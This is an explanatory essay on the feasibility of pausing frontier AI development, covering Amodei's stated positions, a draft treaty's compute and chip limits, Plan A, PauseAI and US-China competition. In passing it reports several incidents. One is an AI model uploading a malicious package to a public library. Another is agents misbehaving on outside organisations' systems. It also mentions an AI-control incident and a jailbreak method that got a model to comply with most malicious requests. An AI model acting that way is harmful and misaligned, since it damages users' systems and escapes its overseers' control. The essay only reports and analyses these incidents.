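Anthropic has been unwilling to pause first since February 2026, when it dropped the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy. As a further reason, the company said a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the missing "wider deliberative process". Stephen Downes, an education writer, repeats the remark in his commentary on Amodei's essay.

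This differs from the argument about less responsible rivals. Even if the next company in line were as careful as Anthropic, a lone pause would leave society without a way to decide how fast AI should advance. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but it depends on no other company pausing in response. Amodei's own account of a "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices, gives some reason to think another company might join the pause.

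Labs sometimes stop or delay work on their own to fix a particular problem. According to thezvi, Altman said on a podcast after the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI had at least partly stopped work to deal with its models' misalignment, and Anthropic delayed training a model that autumn. OpenAI also still pledges in its safety policy to halt at its "critical" tier. In each case the company decides when the problem is serious enough and when it has been fixed, whereas pause advocates want somebody else to make those decisions.

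### What did Amodei say in December?

In a social media post on 6 December 2026, Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause unilaterally, but that both should join a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He thought the chances of one were "very low", especially of "keeping it in place for an extended period of time", but added that "we should try". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes the post.

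*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) treats a verifiable global freeze that includes China as a single condition, but it combines three: China must take part, the pause must cover the whole world, and each party must be able to check on the others. An agreement between the United States and China alone might not qualify, even if every leading lab were in one of the two countries. Amodei's greatest doubt is whether a pause would last. He gave no figure for "very low", so he could have meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand.

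In the post he said he would accept a pause on the right terms, which goes further than anything he wrote in the autumn. In September he asked governments to coordinate on pace, and a week before the post he called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible. His support requires little of Anthropic unless talks succeed, since the company would keep building in the meantime.

He thinks a "global slowdown" is more realistic, and International Business Times quotes his description of how it might come about:

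- Strong regulation paces the frontier in democracies.
- Chip export controls, crackdowns on distillation and better security at the labs slow China down enough for democracies to afford this.
- China slows itself a little, because the Communist Party sees AI as a political threat, much as it saw the country's technology industry.
- The two sides negotiate some restraint, such as hotlines for reporting incidents and a ban on the most horrific military uses of AI.

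Only the last of these requires China's agreement. In a coordinated pause, both countries would stop because each could see that the other had stopped, whereas in Amodei's slowdown, the United States goes more slowly because it has made sure that China can't catch up. Someone who thinks a treaty to stop AI is hopeless could still find this plausible. But the plan depends on the United States keeping its lead, and it would be hard to present to Beijing as a fair bargain.

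The table lists these positions by date. A dash means the source in the last column records no view on that point.

| Person or company | Date | Pausing alone | Coordinated pause or slowdown | Stated odds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | Autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed | Slowing or stopping AI is fundamentally impossible | None beyond "impossible" | Puel |
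| Anthropic | June 2026 | — | Calls for a globally coordinated pause mechanism | — | Axios |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | — | The world may one day need to pace AI, and should develop the tools | — | thezvi |
| Dario Amodei | September 2026 | Commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators, not to a pause | Governments should attempt global coordination on pace | — | Amodei |
| Sam Altman | September 2026 | Promises embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Agrees on the need to pace | — | Reece |
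| Elon Musk | September 2026 | — | Supports Amodei's essay | — | Puel |
| Demis Hassabis | September 2026 | — | In dialogue with the other three | — | Shultz |
| Dario Amodei | 6 December 2026 | No, for Anthropic and for the US industry | Yes, if it is global and verifiable and includes China | "Very low" | International Business Times |

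## What do pause advocates propose, and why do they think it can be done?

In her December 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace argued that people worried about AI had given up on slowing it down without thinking it through. Grace surveys AI researchers for a group called AI Impacts, and she published the essay almost four years before Amodei wrote of a global pause that "we should try". She wrote that many of her peers assumed slowing AI would take something like a world government, or terrorism. She pointed to milder means, such as regulation, professional norms and researchers declining to do the most dangerous work.

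Grace also disputed that people will inevitably build any technology that is valuable enough. She listed cases in which people had held back despite large potential gains, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). She objected to calling AI an arms race. Countries race to build weapons because the winner gains something, she argued, but a country would gain nothing by building AI first if nobody could control it.

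People discuss slowing down AI more than they did when she wrote the essay. The Future of Life Institute's open letter followed three months later, and by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both said that development should slow. But AI has advanced faster since the essay, and no treaty limits it. Advocates have since described in more detail what a pause would require, and one proposal includes the wording of a treaty.

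### What is in the draft treaty?

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete draft of an international agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, a commentary and a list of precedents.

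The United States and China would be the founding members of an executive council, and other countries could join the agreement with or without a seat on it. The council would act only by consensus. A technical body below it would track chips, inspect data centres and decide which research was off limits, subject to a veto by either country. Requiring both countries' agreement makes the limits hard to loosen under political pressure. But the council must also approve surprise inspections of suspicious sites, so each founder could block inspections on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by having both countries' intelligence services run their own checks.

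The draft measures training in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, the individual sums that a computer performs. It sets three thresholds:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP, but less than those limits, must submit the code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

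Smaller training runs need no permission. The highest threshold is low even by the standards of 2025, when training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 existing models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not train others like them. The researchers set the limit low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect.

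Limits on training mean little if developers can train in secret, so the draft also covers chips. Its unit is the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. The reason for choosing 16 is how long a training run takes:

training time = total FLOP / (number of chips × useful FLOP per second per chip)

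Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second. At that rate, sixteen H100s would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The table gives the times for larger groups and how soon the authors think authorities could register them all.

| Chips (in H100s) | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
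| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Year 2 |

The biggest data centres could exceed the highest limit in an afternoon, so inspectors would have to watch them continuously. The treaty text gives each country 120 days to register every group of more than 16 chips, but the authors estimate that finding the smallest groups would take up to two years.

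### Why would the treaty restrict research?

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train a model that requires 81 times as much today, so a fixed limit on training compute would be nearly useless.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, methods of training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work and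 protect whistleblowers.

The authors acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". The research restrictions are also probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, since a few people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI unnoticed. The rest of the treaty depends on these restrictions, because every improvement in methods reduces the number of chips needed to build dangerous AI.

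### What would happen to countries that refuse?

Members would sell no AI chips, or equipment for making them, to countries outside the agreement. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an action as aggression.

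The same measures could apply to a member that cheats or leaves. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips before withdrawing. The threat of such measures might deter a small country, but it is much harder to believe that the United States would bomb a data centre in China, or the reverse, when both have nuclear weapons. These two countries are also the best able to build superintelligence in secret.

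### How would it start, and what could make it fail?

Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical way to reach the full treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or other critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines of communication, tell each other confidentially where their data centres are, and give notice of major training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The treaty would take effect only after that, giving the world time to work on safety and eventually to build superintelligence.

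The early steps resemble the limited agreements that Amodei considers realistic, so a pause advocate and a frontier builder could support the same opening talks while disagreeing about whether those talks will ever lead to a halt.

The authors acknowledge that there is no political will for the treaty yet and that the United States would have to give up its lead in AI. They also acknowledge that inspections might leak secrets and that governments might abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. A country outside the treaty could build superintelligence, or a member could do so secretly.

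Another of their warnings has become more serious since 2025. They thought the treaty was technically feasible if governments adopted it immediately, partly because the AI of the time didn't seem able to speed up AI research much. If existing models could do that, stopping new training would not be enough. Inspectors would also have to monitor what those models were doing, which is more invasive and may be much harder. Now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, a treaty would probably need stronger controls on existing models than the 2025 draft describes.

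### How do Plan A and PauseAI's proposal differ?

*AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Plan A is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, explains how the agreement works. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and find an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They put these in data centres that each side can audit with monitoring technology that would take another year or two to develop. Companies keep training better models at first, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together.

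In 2035 they stop development, with AIs about as capable as the most brilliant people. These AIs work on how to make their successors safe, in sealed data centres where guards and other AIs watch over them. Development towards superintelligence restarts in 2040. The team rejects a permanent halt, which it calls Plan S. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the team expects such a halt to collapse within years or decades, and thinks a secret project becomes more likely to succeed the longer the halt lasts.

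Under Plan A, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor. Someone who opposes a pause because it would delay cures for diseases has much less reason to oppose this one.

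Plan A and the 2025 draft differ most over whether AI can help solve the problem. In Plan A, brilliant but possibly untrustworthy AIs do most of the safety research. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an "irresponsible gamble", since early systems may be neither safe to use nor good enough at the work. Plan A would also make research public so that nobody gains an advantage by keeping discoveries secret, although publishing everything would also help anyone running a hidden project. The draft would restrict research instead.

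PauseAI, an activist group that protests outside AI labs, makes a shorter case in *The Feasibility of a Pause*. It wants a treaty that limits computing power, and suggests that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency evaluate the largest models. The pause would last until it is safe to continue. But PauseAI also claims that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, could stop cutting-edge development, because China is "pretty far behind" and could join later. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

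| | 2025 draft | Plan A | PauseAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act first | The United States and China | The United States and China | Ideally many countries, but the United States could start alone |
| What stops | Large training runs | Progress past a shared ceiling, then all progress in 2035 | Training of the most capable models |
| Research on better methods | Restricted | Public | — |
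| When development resumes | When it is safe, perhaps after decades | 2040 | When it is safe |

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A simply assumes that America makes good choices, but tries to portray China's behavior realistically. Plan A suggests that China might sign because it shares some of the same fears, and because an enforced tie is attractive to the country that is losing. That is plausible, but a tie also gives the United States, which is winning, a reason to refuse. The scenario deals with American reluctance by assuming a wise president. A reader commenting on the announcement objected that a government frightened enough to make this deal might prefer to take over the AI companies itself.

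### Do a few chipmakers make a pause enforceable?

PauseAI's main technical argument is that governments can control AI through chips, much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used for AI, while Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. A secret copy of this supply chain would be very hard to build.

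That is good evidence that governments could track new chips, but weaker evidence that they could track chips companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which also has its own growing chip industry.

These companies are also located where the United States can use its influence over them to deny chips to China, but China can't do the same to the United States. For a treaty to reassure both sides, the United States and its partners would have to let Chinese inspectors into their factories. Taiwan would have to accept inspections too, though China doesn't recognise it as a country. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which international inspectors already visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

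### Are large data centres too big to hide?

A single H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, plus power for cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines, the waste heat and the buildings. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find a data centre with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and think finding groups of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

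But 1,000 chips could reach the draft's highest limit in 12 days, so a data centre doesn't have to be enormous to break the rules. The limit is deliberately low, though, which makes this less alarming. If a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP to train, those 1,000 chips would need more than three years. The argument therefore holds better for a quick attempt to build superintelligence than for a small, slow project, and it weakens as training methods improve.

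### Do governments share an interest in stopping?

A superintelligence that nobody controls would threaten every country, whoever built it. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that it faced a threat none of its members would choose (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). A week earlier he had called for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls (BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns*, 2026). PauseAI argues that a government that sees uncontrollable AI as a danger to its own people has a reason to stop other countries from building it.

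This gives governments a reason to want an agreement, but not necessarily a reason to stop first. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence kills everyone, whichever country builds it. If the government stops alone, the 10% risk remains, and its rival gets the power if all goes well. The risk goes away only if both stop.

A pause also requires governments to believe in the danger. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI, and experts disagree about the risk. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A shared danger has also failed to produce agreement before. Bengio recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, but the plan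 failed within a year because neither side would stop competing first.

### Could public opposition or an accident force a pause?

Germany's response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan is one of the advocates' better examples. German opposition to nuclear energy rose from 31% to 73% within a year. The government closed the country's last reactors in 2023, at an estimated cost of between €18 billion and €250 billion. Nuclear energy had supplied about a fifth of Germany's power. So a rich democracy can shut down a valuable industry because voters have turned against it. But Germany could act alone, could get its energy from other sources, and lost no military advantage when other countries kept their reactors.

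PauseAI says that almost 70% of the public supports a pause. Other polls of Americans found majorities of 51% to 61%, depending on the question. This support may not be very strong, since only 4% of people in one of those polls named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. Chinese opinion is less clear. PauseAI also expected little resistance from lobbyists, but the number of groups lobbying on AI in the United States rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023.

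PauseAI expects mass unemployment or a serious incident, often called a "warning shot", to win over people who would not otherwise consider a pause. The events of 2026 partly test this expectation. The Hugging Face incident helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down, and by late September he, Altman and Bengio were addressing the UN Security Council about the danger. In October, 400 scientists called for an international AI regulator and for companies to publicly disclose AI security breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

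Powerful people quickly changed what they were willing to say after an incident that did little damage, but this hasn't produced a pause. A worse accident might, but waiting for one is risky even if the accident kills nobody, because an AI capable of frightening governments into a treaty may also be capable of speeding up AI research. By then, a ban on new training would no longer be enough.

### Should people who worry about AI leave the labs?

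Some advocates don't want to wait for governments. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his written statement that neither company "is acting responsibly".

Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of competition, though he didn't dismiss it as fake. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build such powerful AI. He said his colleagues could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He later told Time that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people took the race as given and tried to make their own part of it safe.

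Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, though he and Coxon agree that AI could kill everyone and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. A difference in their risk estimates is therefore unlikely to explain their choices. They disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it.

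On 8 October, Bengio asked employees of AI labs who put safety first to leave the labs. He addressed them as researchers he had trained or who had built on his work, and admitted that he had once ignored warnings because he wanted to keep doing research he loved. He thinks the labs' safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with releasing the next model. He invited people to join efforts such as his non-profit LawZero, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million.

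Bengio also wrote that he did not expect sufficient government regulation in time. His appeal therefore depends on his beliefs that safety staff achieve too little inside the companies and could help build a safer kind of AI elsewhere, not on a pause being likely. He concedes that they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Paul Christiano had made the opposite choice a month earlier by joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

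The effect of leaving depends partly on a person's job. Coxon worked on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his departure slightly reduced the effort going into making AI more capable. If Hubinger left, Anthropic would lose a safety researcher and might not slow down at all. But resignations can influence people outside the company. Public fear of AI grew in the weeks after workers began quitting with warnings, according to Digital Journal's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). If that fear makes governments more willing to negotiate, a safety researcher who resigns publicly could do more for a pause than one who stays, even while making the company she leaves more dangerous.

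## Would a pause by one country or company hand the lead to others?

Coxon says his former colleagues kept working because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Builders usually give this reason for not pausing alone, and politicians apply it to countries. They argue that if a careful developer stops, a worse one will take the lead and the world will be in more danger.

For that to be right, four things must be true:

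- Rivals keep going when the leader stops.
- They catch up before the pause has done its work.
- AI is more dangerous, or people use it worse, when those rivals lead.
- That harm is greater than the safety gained during the pause.

A critic has to refute only one of these, and most of the replies to the argument concentrate on one.

### What is Anthropic's case for staying ahead of China?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, makes the case in detail. It describes two possible worlds in 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese labs from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is growing, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, the United States has left the loopholes open and Chinese models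 are only a few months behind. China uses them for hacking and repression, and sells cheap, adequate AI to much of the world.

Anthropic fears that AI could strengthen repression by replacing the many people authoritarian governments have always needed to watch and punish everyone else. Needing those people limits how far such governments can go. The paper's military example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. Anthropic gave selected partners access to it in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had made those repairs.

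The paper also gives a safety reason to avoid a close race. When Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind, companies on both sides feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. A pause that used up the American lead would end in that situation, leaving researchers less time to apply whatever they had learned during the pause.

Anthropic, however, dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. If there is no finish line, a country that falls six months behind can catch up, so a short pause does less to weaken its position. But the company argues that a country that gets ahead may find it easier to stay there, because AI increasingly helps to build its successors.

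### Which rivals would gain from a pause?

If Anthropic paused while OpenAI and Google continued, it would fall behind them, but the American lead over China would hardly change, because that lead depends on the best American lab. China would gain ground only if all the leading American labs paused. Fear of China is therefore a reason to oppose a national pause, while a company might refuse to pause alone for fear that less careful American labs would get ahead.

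Congress could keep a slowdown at one American lab from handing the lead to another by making them all slow down together. Builders largely accept this. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or America's lead, and in November he proposed a law to bring it about. Such a law may not come soon. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that America could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

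A law would also allow a longer pause than any company could take alone. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By those figures, the whole American industry could pause for perhaps twice as long as its leading company could alone before a rival caught up.

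The case against a lone company pausing is weaker if its closest rivals are about as careful as it is. It is hard to show that the other American labs are much less careful than Anthropic. OpenAI's models caused the worst known incident of 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that Python programmers use (Gangwar 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Amodei also says, in a footnote to his November essay, that the "race to the top" still works to some extent when Anthropic isn't leading.

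### How far ahead is the United States?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many tests into a single score for each model. By that measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. These figures run to about the end of 2025.

The gap in months between Chinese and American models is hard to measure because each country's top score rises only when a lab releases a better model. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so Alibaba was a little over three months behind. The leading models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released between September and December scored about the same as the July one, so by December the same comparison gave a gap of more than seven months.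 The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that the gap also depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the American one just above or just below it. He prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and measure the distance between the lines.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether Chinese models are catching up with American ones. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been only four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese labs make many of the strongest open models, so the Chinese lag may have shrunk early in the year, though this finding doesn't compare countries directly. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3% in October, the lowest on record. This doesn't contradict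 the other estimates, because a small difference in scores can still take many months to make up. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

America's lead in computing power is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the American share of total AI compute at 77% and China's at 12%. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the ratio as ten to one and growing. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, China's Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

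| What is compared | Period | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models | Early 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, by Amodei's estimate | November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | ABC News |
| Scores of the top Chinese and American models | October 2026 | About 3% | China Daily |
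| Total AI compute | 2025 | 77% against 12% | RAND |
| Chip output of Nvidia and Huawei | 2026 | 25 to 1 | Anthropic |

Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones with far fewer chips. This is partly because, as RAND notes, even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. Most of the rest goes to serving customers and running experiments, so a country with far less compute can still train a few very good models.

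### How much do Chinese labs depend on American technology?

Chhabra (2025), who testified to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. American law already forbids the sale of the best chips to China, but Chinese labs have found ways around it. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was possible because the law covered selling chips but not renting them remotely.

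Labs can use distillation to work around a shortage of ideas as well as chips. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American companies and systematically collect their models' answers. A former ByteDance researcher described this as a shortcut that spares labs from building their own sources of training data. Anthropic has a commercial reason to complain because it sells the models those labs copy, but OpenAI and Google have made the same complaint. Chip controls may make distillation harder, since a lab still needs a lot of computing power to train a model on the answers it collects.

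On 19 November 2026 the US government closed the route through foreign data centres, at least on paper. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that rents significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives in the government's unit of chip performance, is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which announced the measure as a rule on "super intelligence technology", says it stops companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS 2026).

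Chinese developers seem to expect the rule to hurt them. Moonshot thinks the gap between its major releases would grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the controls and OpenAI's and Anthropic's new defences against distillation were already delaying Z.AI's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the outlook for the whole industry as dire.

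Most of this is still a forecast. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and the government is taking public comments on the rule until January. Suppliers are liable only if they know how a customer will use the chips, which leaves smugglers and careless sellers some ways around the rule. Chinese labs have found new loopholes after Washington closed earlier ones. But if Moonshot's estimate is right, the controls could give American labs a good deal more time in which to slow down.

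### Could the United States use its lead to slow down?

The most direct reply to fears of China catching up is that a lead is useful only if it is put to use. Parrack (2026), writing for the research group Forethought, argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US can give up some months of its lead to work on safety and security, because its main advantage, about nine to one in compute, would remain. Parrack is defending pacing rather than a halt.

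The argument depends on how much extra computing power speeds up research. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that at equal capability the American lab would work about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. If the square-root rule also held for smaller advantages, an American lab that used twice as much computing power for research as its Chinese rival would still advance about 1.4 times as fast, and would have more than 40% of its computing power left for other things, such as safety work. A lab that slowed down too much could also speed up again.

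Even if research gave no advantage, the United States could run far more AI workers. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the United States has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. China then has half a unit left to run its models, and the United States has eight and a half, or 17 times as much. Parrack thinks this would be enough to put several AI defenders against every AI attacker China could field.

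Slowing down may delay a lab less than it seems, because accidents cause delays too. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have misbehaved on their systems. A lab that worked more steadily might finish just as early. Parrack also points out that a lead is worth little if a foreign government can steal the models. Frontier labs aren't on track to protect them from state spies, and a slower pace would give labs time to improve their security.

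The best objection is that total compute may be the wrong thing to compare. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China only has to gather enough chips in one place for one lab to match the Americans. It estimates that China has enough to equal a training run on the scale of xAI's 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis, and might keep up as clusters grow to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. American companies compete with one another and can't easily pool their chips. Keeping up gets harder for China later, because a single frontier model may need millions of chips by 2030. The American compute advantage is therefore a better reason for confidence about the next decade than about the next two years, when Amodei thinks the dangerous period could come.

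China may also slow down if America does. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) suggest asking what the gap would be if American labs slowed. They divide Chinese progress into what comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and what comes from America through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. If American labs stopped producing better models, Chinese labs would have nothing new to distil and would have to make every further advance themselves. How much this would extend America's lead depends on how much of China's progress is copied.

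Builders have complained about copying more than anyone, so they can hardly deny that it matters. But they answer that it explains only part of China's progress. Chinese labs have excellent researchers, and a lab that is seven months behind still has seven months of published ideas and released models to absorb, after which it might continue on its own. The copying argument supports slowing down or pausing for a limited time, but it doesn't establish that China would stop.

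A pause looks more feasible on Anthropic's own figures than the company usually suggests. It says that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If both are right, America could pause that long without falling behind. But the two countries would then be level just as AI reached its most dangerous stage, which is the race Anthropic most wants to avoid. A pause half as long as the lead would be safer. Nobody has a 24-month lead yet, though, and a pause that began today would have to fit within the current lead of 6 to 12 months.

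### Would AI be more dangerous if China led?

Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese labs are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs published any safety test results in 2025, and none published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When an American government centre used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often release open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove completely.

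This is good evidence about misuse by criminals and terrorists, but much weaker evidence about whether a lab would lose control of a superhuman system, which is what most pause advocates fear. The clearest loss of control so far happened at OpenAI, and Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Amodei has proposed that democracies coordinate their rules and share chips among themselves. Ryan (2026) objects in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that a catastrophic loss of control over an AI system would hurt countries both inside and outside the coalition. Builders answer that the most careful developer should therefore be first, because its system is the least likely to escape control.

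Both sides can be right about this and still disagree about pausing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American lab in a hurry has a 20% chance of losing control, the same lab with an extra year has a 10% chance, and a Chinese lab has a 25% chance. If p is the probability that an American pause hands China the lead, the risk after a pause is:

10% × (1 − p) + 25% × p

This is less than 20% as long as p is below two thirds, so a pause makes sense unless it is quite likely to make America lose the lead. Suppose someone else thinks Chinese leadership would be terrible even if nobody lost control of AI, and counts it as equivalent to a 60% chance of catastrophe. Replacing 25% with 60% lowers the limit on p to one fifth. These two people could agree about how fast China would catch up and how much a year of safety research is worth, but they would disagree about whether AI controlled by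 an authoritarian government is nearly as bad as AI that nobody controls.

Another reply is that China may not be trying to build superintelligence first. In a report, JPMorganChase researchers describe the United States and China as having different strategies. American companies expect the best models to bring a decisive advantage. China puts more weight on spreading good-enough models through its economy, building AI into machines and selling its technology abroad. If so, Chinese companies might respond to an American pause by selling the technology they already had.

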